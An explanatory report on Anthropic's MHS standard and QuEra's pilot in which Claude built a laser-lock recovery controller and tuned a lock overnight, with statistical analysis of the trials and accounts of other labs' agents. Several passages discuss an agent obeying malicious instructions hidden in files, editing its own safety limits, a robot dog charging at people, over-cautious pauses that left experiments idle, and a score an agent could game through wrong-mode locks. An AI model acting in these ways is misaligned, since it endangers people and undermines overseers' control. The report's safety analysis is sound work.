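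The most detailed public account of limits in an MHS driver comes from MBF Bioscience, which makes the laser-scanning microscope software ScanImage. MBF's driver, still in testing, checks the complete configuration before it prepares the microscope to scan, because two settings that are acceptable separately can be harmful together, such as a high laser power and a very small scan area. Once a scan is running, the agent can change only a few settings. An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware without waiting for earlier commands.

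Enforcing such limits in the driver is safer than relying on instructions to the model. The model might violate an instruction such as "keep the piezo below 100 volts" because it confuses two units, loses track of the instruction during a long run or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a file. In each case, a check in the driver blocks a command that exceeds the limit. The check also applies to scripts that send commands through the driver without a model.

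However, the check is independent of the agent only if the agent can't rewrite the driver or reach the device by another route. If an agent can edit its own limits, they give little more protection than written instructions. This matters because agents help to set up MHS devices. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, by the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that is adding MHS to its robotics software, says that agents operate within the declared limits "by default". MBF Bioscience uses the same words, but neither explains who can change the default.

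Software limits should add to a machine's physical protections, not replace them. Similarly, the robot specification from the OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, lets software report a robot's safety state for information, but not for use in safety functions.

There is little evidence so far on how well the MHS limits work. noze reports that the Carnegie Mellon team deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop, and that the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but the test was small. Even if the six were a random sample of possible faults, a system that misses 39% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

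### Errors that stay within the limits

A limit can block a command that is dangerous in every situation the designers considered, but it doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted command that makes no sense for a particular experiment. The Carnegie Mellon agent, for instance, started one experiment at a concentration that the equipment allowed but that was too high to give a useful result. At Genentech, Claude responded to bubbles in a sample by repeating a permitted action, which made more bubbles.

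A wrong-mode lock is the same type of error, because every setting is within its range. An engineer could add an interlock that stops the machine from running jobs unless the wavemeter shows the right wavelength. But the engineer would first have to know about wrong-mode locks, and the interlock would fail if the wavemeter were badly calibrated.

Permitted commands can also be dangerous when people are nearby. In a separate Anthropic experiment, a robot dog following its instructions charged towards a team of programmers until the organizer grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt. A speed limit would have made the dog less dangerous, but to avoid charging at the team, it would have needed to detect people or stay out of their area.

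Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still requires expert oversight, because the model learns about the physical world through text and images. Experts can catch mistakes that the driver allows, but only if they are watching or the agent stops to ask. An agent that runs overnight needs either very good limits or equipment on which a mistake would do little harm. QuEra's separate testbed was equipment of that kind.

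An attacker who takes over an agent's account could also ruin experiments using only permitted commands. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement does not describe how MHS checks an agent's identity, restricts its permissions, protects drivers from tampering or records its commands. These gaps matter more for a quantum computer at a customer's site than for a testbed in QuEra's building.

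### Status in December 2026

MHS is still a research preview for a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, and others can apply to join. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with these partners, then release the standard as open source with guidance based on what they find. It is also preparing a "physical safety roadmap" to address deliberate misuse.

The standard had not been released as open source by early December. When noze checked two days after the launch, the specification, its licence and a written security model were still private, and there were no public tests for whether a driver follows the standard. Outsiders therefore can't yet examine how the driver turns a user's notes into enforced limits, which is the part of the design that matters most for safety.

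Manufacturers' support is at an early stage too. MBF Bioscience has not released its driver to customers, and AWS provides its version only to preview participants. The AWS software can connect both simulated and real robots to an MHS network, so agents can make some of their mistakes in simulation before they operate real equipment. Simulation would help less with a laser like QuEra's, because the simulator would have to reproduce the laser's hysteresis and mode hops.

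The European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web. These rules will probably matter more for systems in which a model decides whether a machine is safe to run than for fixed limits in a driver, which are not AI.

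## How Claude built and tested the program that recovers the lock

Before the pilot, four QuEra specialists wrote a recovery script by hand. They were a laser-systems engineer, a software engineer, an algorithms specialist and a tester, according to noze's summary of the company's case study. Their script followed the steps a person takes at the bench, in the same order. It worked 58% of the time, and each attempt took about 150 seconds.

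The script was barely faster than a person. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, recovery would take 1/0.58 = 1.7 attempts on average, or a little over four minutes, compared with five to ten minutes for an expert. But the attempts were probably not independent, because rerunning the script would rarely have fixed a failure that was not on its authors' list.

QuEra says the script took two to three weeks to write, while Anthropic says it took several months. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay on the standard's first users, notes the conflict. Anthropic's figure may count working time instead of calendar time. Four people working full time for two to three weeks put in eight to twelve person-weeks, or two to three months of one person's work. QuEra's figure is safer for judging Claude because it makes the human effort look smaller.

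### The development loop

QuEra then gave Claude the same problem and a laser testbed to practise on. Claude operated the testbed within limits that people had set. In *Holding the Light* (web title *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers*), the company values the testbed's hardware at about $0.7 million.

The work went round a loop of four roles. A fresh instance of Claude, with no memory of the earlier conversations, filled each one:

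1. Propose a change that might make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Write the change into the script.
3. Run the script on the live laser and log every step.
4. Read the log and decide what to change next.

During a long run, each fresh instance can start with the current script and the latest log, without searching through a record of hundreds of earlier attempts. The instance that reads the log did not write the code, so it may be less likely to repeat the mistaken assumption behind a bug. But all four instances are the same model, so a gap in what Claude knows about lasers would affect every role.

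The loop repeated hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. By morning, according to noze, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded 96% of the time. Faster recovery also speeds up development, because twelve hours fits 7,200 recoveries of six seconds each, compared with 288 of 150 seconds each. The time Claude needs to think and write code reduces both numbers considerably.

The one productive night was part of a pilot that QuEra says took weeks to get running and also produced sensitivity maps, a safety envelope and calibrations. A sensitivity map records how strongly each control affects the laser, and the safety envelope is the range within which the agent may move those controls. An agent needs at least some of this before it can disturb a laser overnight without supervision.

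QuEra says the testbed did the most to make the pilot possible. Needing a testbed limits who can copy the method. A laboratory with only one suitable laser would have to knock it out of lock hundreds of times and couldn't use it for anything else in the meantime.

### What the engineers did

QuEra's engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof of success. They also caught the agent following plausible but wrong paths.

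Suppose the agent scored its laser-locking scripts by how quickly a bright cavity signal returned. The best-scoring script would lock to the nearest resonance, even in the wrong mode, and its logs would look excellent. An agent that didn't know about wrong-mode locks could spend the night making this script faster, whereas an engineer who knew about them would reject it immediately.

The loop ran overnight without the engineers, so it is hard to see how they reviewed every step. Presumably they approved the plan beforehand and read the logs and code afterwards. Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before an action it considered even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer, so some experiments stayed paused all night. QuEra's team still preferred this to an agent with too little caution.

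*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests approving a procedure and a budget in advance, and requiring a person's decision only for significant departures from them. On a laser testbed, the agent might move any control freely within its limits but need permission to change those limits. Someone would have to decide before the night began which departures are significant.

Claude also could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment. It knew the setup only through commands and readings, and many physical faults produce similar readings. For example, a loose cable and a misaligned mirror can both make a signal fade, but a person can inspect the equipment directly.

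QuEra takes a similar approach to AI agents that write its other software. In a post about its rules for them, the company compares an agent to a strong engineer who has just joined the team. The agent can write code well, but it needs context before it works on the code that controls the machines.

### The recovery controller

Claude's main improvement was to the program's structure. The hand-written script went through its steps in a fixed order. Claude replaced this sequence with a decision tree, which reads the instruments first and then chooses steps based on the readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the program changes only one or two controls, because adjusting the rest would achieve nothing.

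Skipping steps saves time and probably makes recovery more reliable, because every step is another chance to fail. If each step works 95% of the time, a ten-step recovery succeeds in about 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰) and a two-step recovery in about 90%. Unnecessary steps are especially risky in a titanium-sapphire laser, where moving a coarse element can knock the laser out of the correct mode.

In outline, the recovery controller works like this:

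1. Read the state of the instruments, including the cavity signal and the wavemeter.
2. Classify the disturbance from these readings. Nobody tells the program what went wrong.
3. Run the recovery that matches this class of disturbance.
4. Read the cavity signal and the wavemeter again.
5. Report success only if the cavity signal shows a lock and the wavemeter shows the target wavelength.

Even two readings are enough for a rough classification. The table shows what each combination would usually mean for a laser of this type.

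| Wavelength | Cavity signal | Likely state | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Correct lock | None |
| Correct | Low | Lock lost, same mode | Scan the piezo and re-engage the servo |
| Wrong | High | Wrong-mode lock | Release the lock, then move the coarse elements |
| Wrong | Low | Mode hop, no lock | Move the coarse elements, then lock |

The size of the wavelength error can also suggest which element has moved. In the French laser with the 1.6 m ring, a wavemeter accurate to within 200 MHz would distinguish a jump of 150 GHz from one of 19 GHz but might miss one of 187 MHz.

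The check in step 5 matters most at a site with no laser specialist. If the controller reports a failure, somebody knows to fix the laser, but if it reports success with the laser at the wrong frequency, the machine may keep running jobs and returning bad results. The program needs both the cavity signal and a wavemeter reading because the cavity signal can't reveal a wrong-mode lock and the wavemeter is too coarse to confirm that the laser is locked.

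### A fixed program with no model at runtime

The finished controller is an ordinary Python script that now runs without Claude. eWeek's headline, *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, accurately describes Claude's role in helping to build the automation.

A script has important advantages here over a language model that acts step by step. The quickest recoveries take 0.9 seconds, which would leave a model little time to read the instruments and reason about them even once. QuEra can also install exactly the program it tested, whereas a supplier might replace a language model with a new version. The script needs no connection to an AI service, which should help at sites that restrict access to outside networks.

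The program is predictable, but hysteresis makes the laser less predictable, so QuEra still had to repeat each fault many times to find out how often the program recovers the lock.

The controller handles far more cases than the hand-written script, but if a fault fits none of its branches, at best it will accurately report that it failed. Someone must then recover the laser by hand, and the agent may need another session on a testbed to extend the program.

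*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes autonomy in development from autonomy in operation, and argues that evidence about one is not evidence about the other. The trials measured how well the script recovers a laser, not how well Claude would recover one by itself while a customer's jobs waited.

### The 700 trials

QuEra deliberately caused seven types of fault, 100 times each in random order, and timed the controller's response. The controller received no information about which fault had occurred, and the agent took no part. The controller recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%.

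Most faults took between 0.9 and 5.4 seconds to clear, and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds. An expert needs at least five minutes, so even the slowest recovery was about 20 times as fast. The improvement over the hand-written script, from 58% to 99.3%, is harder to measure. If the two figures come from different mixes of faults, part of the gap reflects the difference between the tests.

The trials were blind in that the program was given no information about which fault to expect. But according to noze, they used the same randomized set of disturbances as the development run, so Claude could practice on these types of fault while writing the program. A harder test would have withheld one or two types until the program was finished.

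The result was also better than the 96% success rate in the development run. If that were the program's true rate, it would miss about 28 of 700 trials, and five misses would be extremely unlikely. Either the program improved after that run or the conditions were easier.

QuEra traced all five misses to the same condition in the test setup, not to the software. The controller did not report success in any of them. QuEra was right to count them as misses anyway, because a customer's machine would still be idle. Claude was worst at diagnosing physical conditions of this kind.

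The testbed is in a working laboratory where people walk past, and during the pilot the laser hopped to another mode 43 times without anyone deliberately causing it. It recovered automatically every time. Because nobody chose these faults, they are better evidence about ordinary use than the injected ones. But QuEra credits the agent with recovering from real faults "over the pilot", so some of the hops may have happened before the controller reached its final form.

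### What the counts support

If QuEra repeated the 700 trials, it would probably get a slightly different number of successes. A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates fit the result. One standard choice, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 695/700 and n = 700, the interval runs from 98.3% to 99.7%. The controller's true failure rate in these conditions could therefore be as high as one in 60 or as low as about one in 330.

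A different calculation suits results with no failures at all. If each trial has a probability f of going wrong, the probability that n trials all go right is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 695 of 700 injected faults recovered | Recovery rate between 98.3% and 99.7% |
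| No false success in 700 trials | False-success rate below about 0.4% |
| 43 of 43 spontaneous mode hops recovered | Recovery rate above about 93% |

These calculations assume that the trials were independent, but the five misses may not have been. If one problem with the test setup caused all five, QuEra observed a single bad episode, which is not enough to estimate how often such problems occur. The true uncertainty would then be wider than the calculated interval. The same applies to the 43 hops if several came from one disturbance, such as a busy afternoon in the laboratory.

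The controller reported no false successes in 700 trials. That is encouraging, but only five of the trials tested it, because a false success is possible only when the laser ends up somewhere other than its target. With no false reports in those five, the controller could still misreport up to 45% of failures. The five failures also shared a cause that may have had nothing to do with wrong-mode locks. The number of wrong-mode locks that the controller detected and rejected before reaching a correct lock would be much better evidence of how well the check works.

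The result also depends on how QuEra determined the laser's true frequency in each trial. If it used the controller's wavemeter, a calibration error would have affected the controller and the test in the same way, so the test could not have detected it. Checking the frequency with a second wavemeter or against the response of atoms would rule this out.

### Injected faults and success in the field

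Using 100 trials of each fault is a good way to find out whether the controller has a weak spot. It does not predict what share of faults the controller will recover from in ordinary use, because real faults don't come in equal numbers. The overall success rate is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

where s is the success rate for each type of fault and w is the share of all faults that belong to that type. QuEra's test set every w to one seventh.

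Suppose all five misses belonged to one type, so that its success rate was 95% and the others' was 100%. The overall rate at a customer's site would be 97% if this type made up 60% of faults there (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 100%), and 99.95% if it made up 1%. The estimate for a single type is also much less certain than the overall estimate, because 95 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%.

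Faults outside the seven types could matter more. If they made up a tenth of all faults and the controller recovered from half of them, the overall recovery rate would fall to about 94%, even if the controller handled the seven types as well as it did in the trials. QuEra's older automation already deals with common disturbances, so the remaining faults are likely to include unusual ones.

The 43 spontaneous hops avoid the problem of artificial weights, but they come from one laser in one building and cover only mode hops. A customer's site may have different vibration, air conditioning and equipment. To show with 95% confidence that the controller recovers from more than 99% of naturally occurring faults, QuEra would need it to recover from about 300 in a row, seven times as many as occurred in the pilot.

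*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* asks for other details that would make such results easier to judge: all the trials (including any the experimenters excluded), the distribution of failure types, and how much human help each trial needed. The last would be especially useful for QuEra's customers, who want to know how often they will have to call for help.

### Comparing the two efforts

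The four specialists spent two to three weeks on their script, and the pilot also took weeks, so QuEra's results do not show that Claude shortened the initial development. A comparison of staff hours might favor either approach, because the agent worked unattended overnight, but a task force from several departments had to connect the hardware, set the limits and review the work.

The clearest gain is that the program handles more faults. The hand-written script dealt with the faults its authors had listed, while the agent could cause a fault, watch the program fail and add a branch for it, hundreds of times. The agent could also reuse earlier work. When QuEra moved it to a second wavelength, it already had the sensitivity maps, limits and calibrations from the first campaign, and it found working settings in one night. QuEra's specialists still take weeks to do this for a new wavelength,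 despite their experience.

Claude had some advantages that the specialists may not have had. It started after the team had learned where a fixed sequence of steps failed, and it had a testbed that could run trials all night. With the same testbed and a few more weeks, the specialists could probably have closed much of the gap, since a decision tree is a standard programming technique. They could have started a batch of trials each evening and read the logs the next day, but that would have allowed about one revision a day, while Claude made hundreds in a night.

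Conventional optimization software can also run overnight, and would be cheaper. It normally adjusts numbers, such as how far to sweep the filter or how long to wait before engaging the servo, in a program whose structure somebody has already chosen. Claude changed the structure itself, which made the program faster and more reliable. This is the best argument that a language model contributed more than automated trial and error. To measure its contribution, QuEra could give an optimizer and an agent the same hand-written script, testbed and number of nights, then test both resulting programs on faults that neither had encountered.

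## How Claude tuned the lock for lower noise

The recovery controller returns the laser to its target frequency, but the noise left in the light depends on the feedback loop's settings, which a specialist normally adjusts by hand. In the pilot, Claude searched for better settings on the laser itself and cut the remaining noise to a fifth of its earlier level. Measurements with a separate instrument then showed that Claude's settings performed as well as a specialist's across most of the measured frequencies and much better at 220 kHz, where the manual tune had left a resonance.

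### How laser noise causes gate errors

A quantum gate exposes an atom to laser light for a set time, and the light moves the atom from one state toward another. The Rabi frequency is the number of full cycles, there and back, that the atom would complete each second if the light stayed on. At a Rabi frequency of 1 MHz, a flip from one state to the other takes half a microsecond. If the laser's frequency wanders during that time, the light gets out of step with the atom, and the atom ends up in a slightly different state from the intended one.

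The size of the error depends on how fast the fluctuations are. A noise spectrum, S(f), gives their strength at each rate f, in Hz²/Hz. Jiang, Scott and colleagues found that two components describe their measured spectra well (*Sensitivity of quantum gate fidelity to laser phase and intensity noise*, 2022). One is white noise, which is equally strong at every rate. The other is a servo bump, a hump of extra noise that the lock creates.

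For white noise, *Fast measurement-based generation of large-scale Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger state with atomic nuclear-spin qubits* (2026) gives the error of a single flip as

E = 2π³S/(3Ω)

where Ω is 2π times the Rabi frequency. With S at 100 Hz²/Hz, a level that Jiang and colleagues use as an example, the error is about 0.03% at a Rabi frequency of 1 MHz and a tenth of that at 10 MHz. Faster gates give the noise less time to act.

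A servo bump does the most harm when it lies near the Rabi frequency, because the fluctuations there push the atom in time with its oscillation between states and their effects build up. Much faster fluctuations largely average out during the gate, and much slower ones act like a small constant frequency error, which a short, strong pulse tolerates fairly well. The simulations in *Rydberg mediated entanglement in a two-dimensional neutral atom qubit array* (2019) gave errors of up to 4% for a bump with 1% of the main beam's power, and up to 0.2% for one with 0.1%. The lasers in that experiment had linewidths below 300 Hz, so a narrow linewidth doesn't rule out harmful noise further from the laser's central frequency.

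To predict the error for a complete spectrum, *Benchmarking and fidelity response theory of high-fidelity Rydberg entangling gates* (2024) multiplies the noise at each frequency by the gate's sensitivity there, R(f), and adds up the results:

1 − F = ∫ S(f) R(f) df

Here F is the fidelity. A resonance at 220 kHz therefore matters only if the gate is sensitive at that frequency. Aquila's strongest drive, 15.8 radians per microsecond, corresponds to a Rabi frequency of 2.5 MHz, about 11 times the resonance frequency. An operation that takes 2.3 microseconds to flip an atom has a Rabi frequency of about 220 kHz and would be affected most. The benefit to gate fidelity is unknown because QuEra has not disclosed what the laser is used for, and the pilot measured the light, not the gates.

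### How a lock can add noise

A lock's effect on noise depends on its loop gain, L(f). This is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the correction relative to the fluctuation, and whose phase gives the correction's delay as a fraction of a cycle. If the laser alone would fluctuate by n, the locked laser fluctuates by x = n − Lx, which means x = n/(1 + L). Noise power goes with the square, so

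S_locked(f) = S_free(f) × |1/(1 + L(f))|²

where S_free is the free-running noise, the noise the laser would have without feedback. Where L is large, little noise remains. But wherever |1 + L| is below 1, the lock adds noise. This happens when L is close to −1, because the correction is then about as strong as the fluctuation but arrives half a cycle late. If L reaches −1, the loop oscillates even without a disturbance.

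A simple example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the controller is an integrator, which keeps increasing its correction for as long as an error remains. Its gain is inversely proportional to frequency, and its correction always lags by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. If the rest of the loop adds a 1-microsecond delay, the lag at 220 kHz increases by 79° to 169°. The table shows the noise power relative to no feedback if the gain at 220 kHz is 0.9. The last two rows show the effect of changing one setting. A derivative term responds to how quickly the error changes, and in this example it becomes important above about 440 kHz.

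| Controller | 22 kHz | 220 kHz | 360 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrator | 0.013 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Integrator with half the gain | 0.05 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Integrator with a derivative term | 0.012 | 2.4 | 12 |

The integrator makes the laser about 80 times quieter at 22 kHz but 24 times noisier at 220 kHz. Halving the gain shrinks the noise peak at 220 kHz but quadruples the noise at 22 kHz. The derivative term reduces the noise at 220 kHz but creates a new peak at 360 kHz.

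Real locks behave much the same way. Li, Huie and colleagues (2022) describe stabilization loops as pushing noise to frequencies outside their bandwidth. *High-fidelity non-adiabatic dark state gates for neutral atoms* (2026) models a servo bump as the loop's resonant response near the frequency where its gain is 1. Extra hardware can remove some of the noise instead of moving it, usually by passing the light through a high-quality optical cavity that blocks frequencies away from the centre. Li and colleagues instead compare the laser with light that has passed through its reference cavity and use the difference as an error signal. Better settings can't remove all the noise either, but they need no new hardware and can move it to frequencies where it does less harm.

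The resonance in QuEra's laser was close in frequency to the 234 kHz servo bump that Jiang and colleagues use as an example. A resonance in the laser's electronics or mechanics could produce a similar peak. But the agent almost eliminated QuEra's peak by changing feedback settings, which suggests that the feedback loop was creating it or at least making it much worse.

### Twelve settings and no formula

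According to noze, the twelve settings in QuEra's lock are PID parameters. A PID controller calculates its correction, u, from the error signal, e, in three parts:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A lock with several actuators can have a set of constants for each. These sets depend on each other, because the more drift a slow actuator corrects, the less a faster one has to correct, and two actuators that respond at similar speeds can work against each other.

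Calculating the best combination of settings would require an exact model of the loop. This is impractical because the loop gain depends on every actuator, cable and photodetector, and it changes with temperature and optical alignment. Testing every combination would also take too long. Ten values for each of twelve settings make a trillion combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at one per second.

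A specialist therefore changes a few settings at a time while watching part of the noise spectrum. Experience makes this quick, but the specialist can correct only the noise shown on the display. A change that reduces noise there may increase it elsewhere in the spectrum.

### The search

Claude's search took about 12,500 evaluations, according to QuEra. Each one applied a combination of settings to the live laser and measured the result. If the combination made the lock drop, the system restored the previous settings. QuEra reports no mode hops during the search, which puts the rate below about one in 4,000 evaluations at 95% confidence. A low rate matters for unattended work because a mode hop can leave the laser at the wrong frequency, whereas a dropped lock loses a few seconds.

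The agent's best settings reduced the residual noise fivefold from its level before the search. That baseline was not the specialist's tune. The lock had been running poorly, dropping 1.6 times an hour, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

The search probably caught the 220 kHz resonance because it measured the total size of the error signal, which includes noise at every frequency the detector can pick up. A hump at 220 kHz therefore makes the score worse even if no one is looking at that part of the spectrum. An ordinary optimizer with the same score would have had the same advantage.

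Tuning is the part of the pilot where the case for a language model is weakest. Unlike the recovery program, which needed a new structure, tuning only means choosing twelve numbers, which conventional software does well. The Bayesian search in *Rapid and robust laser-frequency auto-locking using Bayesian-optimization and discrete-wavelet-transformation algorithms* stayed reliable when the laser's power fluctuated by 50%, though its problem was simpler. Such methods often need only a few hundred evaluations to tune a dozen settings. An agent might still save work by setting up the measurements, choosing a sensible score and noticing when a result looks wrong, but QuEra's results don't show how much these contributed apart from the search itself.

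### The soak test

A soak test runs a system for a long time to see whether it stays stable. QuEra left the laser running unattended with the new settings for about 19 hours, and the lock did not drop once. At the earlier rate, the expected number of drops was

1.6 × 19 ≈ 30

If drops occurred independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Drops tend to cluster, which makes a quiet spell more likely than this, but luck is still a very poor explanation. Different conditions are a more serious possibility. If the earlier rate came from busy working days and much of the soak test ran at night, when fewer people walked past, part of the improvement came from the building being quieter.

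The test is less informative about how reliable the lock now is. If the true rate is r drops an hour, the probability of none in 19 hours is e^(−19r). Setting this to 5% gives

r = 3.0/19 ≈ 0.16 per hour

A lock that drops about once every six hours would therefore still pass this test one time in 20. That would be a tenth of the earlier rate, but often enough to interrupt a long calculation. To show with the same confidence that the lock drops less than once a week, QuEra would need to run it for three weeks without a drop.

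### The comparison with a specialist

The search scored its settings with the lock's own error signal, which can be misleading. The photodetector and its electronics add some noise of their own, m. The controller can't tell this from a real change in the laser's frequency, so it corrects for both. The error signal and the laser's actual fluctuation are then

e = (n + m)/(1 + L)

x = (n − Lm)/(1 + L)

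As L grows, the error signal e shrinks towards zero, but the laser's fluctuation approaches −m because the lock copies the detector's noise onto the light. A search that used only e would score this as an improvement. The signal's size in volts also depends on how much light reaches the detector, so a change in alignment could make a laser look quieter.

An out-of-loop measurement avoids these problems because it uses an instrument that neither the feedback nor the search can influence. JILA (2025), a physics institute in Colorado, describes a case in which atoms revealed a noise spike while the laser seemed to be running correctly. A common method that doesn't need atoms is to split the laser beam, send one part through a long fibre and recombine the two, which compares the light with itself a moment earlier. *Qubit syndrome measurements with a high fidelity Rb-Cs Rydberg gate* (2026) did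 this with 10 km of fibre and found that laser noise was a key contributor to the errors in its Rydberg pulses. The method could measure servo bumps accurately on only two of the lasers, at 1005 and 1040 nm, because the signals from the others were too weak.

QuEra used a phase noise analyser. According to noze, a specialist first retuned the same laser from scratch, using their usual method and without seeing the agent's result. This was a good precaution, because a specialist who knew about the 220 kHz peak would have looked for it.

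The manual tune and the agent's tune were equally quiet across most of the band. At 220 kHz, the agent's settings suppressed the resonance about a thousandfold. If that figure refers to noise power, as is usual for a spectrum, |1 + L| must have grown by a factor of about 32. Even if the agent's settings add no noise at 220 kHz, |1 + L| was only about 0.03 under the manual tune, so the loop was close to oscillating there.

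A measure similar to linewidth also fell, from 58 to 21 kHz. If independent noise contributions add as squares in this measure, the noise that the agent removed accounts for

√(58² − 21²) ≈ 54 kHz

or about 87% of the original noise power. Nearly all of the difference between the two tunes could therefore come from one peak, which fits with their being equal elsewhere. It also means that the specialist might have closed most of the gap in one more short session after seeing a wider spectrum. The remaining 21 kHz is well above QuEra's illustrative tolerance of ±1 kHz, but the two numbers may not be comparable. A tolerance can refer to the laser's average frequency, while a linewidth measure includes fast fluctuations around that average.

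This comparison with one specialist on one laser supports the conclusion that the agent reached expert quality without an expert present, but not that the agent is generally better. The fivefold improvement has a different baseline, so it can't be used to compare the agent with the specialist.

noze gives another set of numbers that seems to contradict this. In its account, the specialist's tuning left an error of 15.7 millivolts, which Claude reduced to 1.55 over 363 experiments and 16 unattended hours. That is a tenfold improvement on the specialist. It is hard to reconcile with the analyser's results, in which the linewidth measure differs by less than a factor of three. The figures closely match QuEra's description of a later overnight run at a second wavelength, where the lock also became about ten times quieter, so they may come from that run. noze does not say so, and QuEra's account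 is the safer guide to the baseline.

### The second wavelength

Good settings for one wavelength may be bad for another. Mirror reflectivity, photodetector sensitivity and laser power all vary with wavelength, and each can alter the strength of the error signal and therefore the loop gain. In the table's example, a signal twice as strong would turn the half-gain integrator into the full-gain one and raise the noise at 220 kHz from 3 to 24 times the free-running level.

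QuEra therefore has to commission the laser again for each new wavelength. In its one unattended night at the second wavelength, the agent made the lock about ten times quieter than it was at the start of that night.

The agent started with the sensitivity maps, safety envelope and calibrations from the first campaign. The maps would save many evaluations by letting the agent concentrate on the settings that matter most. A fair estimate of the time saved would divide the time spent on this groundwork among all the wavelengths and lasers that reuse it. One night is a good estimate of how long the next wavelength would take on the same laser, but a different model of laser might need new maps and limits.

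It is also unclear how much of a normal commissioning the night's work replaced. QuEra says the agent worked out the settings from scratch, but if it made the lock ten times quieter, a lock must already have existed. Commissioning can also include physical jobs, such as aligning optics or replacing mirrors, which the agent couldn't do through software. Most likely, the agent automated the search for settings on hardware that people had already prepared.

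In August 2026, the tuning workflow still needed Claude each time it ran, unlike the recovery controller. This is less of a drawback for tuning than it would be for recovery, because tuning can wait for a quiet period and the lock can then use the resulting twelve settings without Claude. A site without access to Claude could keep running on its existing settings, but when those stopped working well, it would need a specialist, a conventional optimizer or a scripted version of the search.

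## What other laboratories found when language models ran their instruments

QuEra's pilot covered one laser. Other laboratories have let language models run atom arrays, superconducting chips and microscopes, in one case for 90 days. The models handled long series of routine measurements well, but often needed a person's help when a problem had a physical cause that did not appear in the instrument readings.

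### Three places to keep expert knowledge

An agent needs expert knowledge of an instrument to calibrate it. In QuEra's recovery work, that knowledge ended up in the controller, which runs without Claude.

Guo and colleagues, who run the neutral-atom machine in Beijing, keep the knowledge their agent needs in documents called Skills. Each Skill describes one job, the settings the agent may change and the criteria for accepting the result. Seven cover instruments, such as the wavemeter, and five cover calibrations, such as aligning the Rydberg lasers with the atoms. The agent reads the relevant Skill, starts a measurement, analyses the data and decides what to do next, so the laboratory needs a language model every day. The team switched off the agent's built-in memory, so any lasting lesson has to go into a Skill, where an experimentalist reviews it. Because the knowledge is outside the model,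 the laboratory can change models without retraining, and it used three versions of GLM during the study.

Better documentation helped this agent a great deal. Before each experiment, it had to find settings left over from the previous one. In one case, a leftover list of pulse durations would have repeated the whole scan once for every entry. At first the agent took several minutes over such checks and kept stopping to ask which settings to change. Once the Skill explained what each setting meant physically, the agent identified the ones to change directly.

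A third approach puts some of the knowledge into the model itself. In *Vibe Calibration*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, by training it further on examples from their own laboratory. They recorded an agent calibrating qubits while experts corrected it, then kept the steps that the experts approved, each with about 30 preceding messages. Just 120 of these examples were enough to adapt the model. The fine-tuned model still follows Skills. A laboratory can run an open model on its own computers, which would suit a site that restricts outside connections.

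Fine-tuning can also make a model inflexible. Xu and colleagues gave four fine-tuned models a new Skill for a chip that was not in their training data. The 35-billion-parameter model trained on the 120 approved steps followed the new Skill in all six sessions. The same base model trained on 8,796 short texts about calibration sometimes went back to the old procedure. Both 4-billion-parameter models failed, one by repeating the old procedure word for word and the other because it could no longer use its tools properly. The equivalent mistake on a laser would be to use one wavelength's settings at another.

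Kimi K2.6, a larger model that Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune, made 69 tool calls in response to three user messages but did not reliably carry out the requested measurement. It kept re-examining files and reinterpreting the request. When it finally started a scan, the command hit a time limit before the scan was complete.

| Design | Where the knowledge is | Model needed in daily use | Response to a new situation |
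|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra's recovery controller | Program | None | Extend the program |
| Guo and colleagues | Documents | General-purpose | Edit a document |
| Xu and colleagues | Documents and model | Smaller, fine-tuned | Edit a document, perhaps retrain the model |

A fixed program suits laser recovery, which has to be fast and has a simple test of success. Using an agent every day makes more sense when choosing the next measurement takes judgment. The two designs also work well together. In Beijing, the agent decides which measurement to make, a fixed program carries it out, and conventional electronics control the timing.

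### Speed and quality

The Beijing agent completed more than 850 tasks in 90 days. Some were single measurements, and others were complete maintenance rounds, in which it prepared the atoms' state, aligned the Rydberg beams and calibrated the excitation. It also adjusted the six settings of a two-qubit gate.

The log contains 877 records in four classes. A record is "accepted" if the result passed every check, "warning or inconclusive" if it missed a criterion or was impossible to judge, "failed" if the measurement gave no acceptable value, and "not judged" if nobody recorded a verdict. The verdicts rate the measurements, not the agent's decisions, so an agent that correctly stops after a bad measurement still leaves a "failed" record, and an "accepted" measurement may have been unnecessary.

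Guo and colleagues did not compare the agent with conventional operation on decision quality, human effort or throughput. Experimentalists started each task or group of tasks with an instruction, and decided what to do whenever the documents did not cover a case. The study therefore shows that an agent can do this work for three months under supervision, but not how much staff time it saves.

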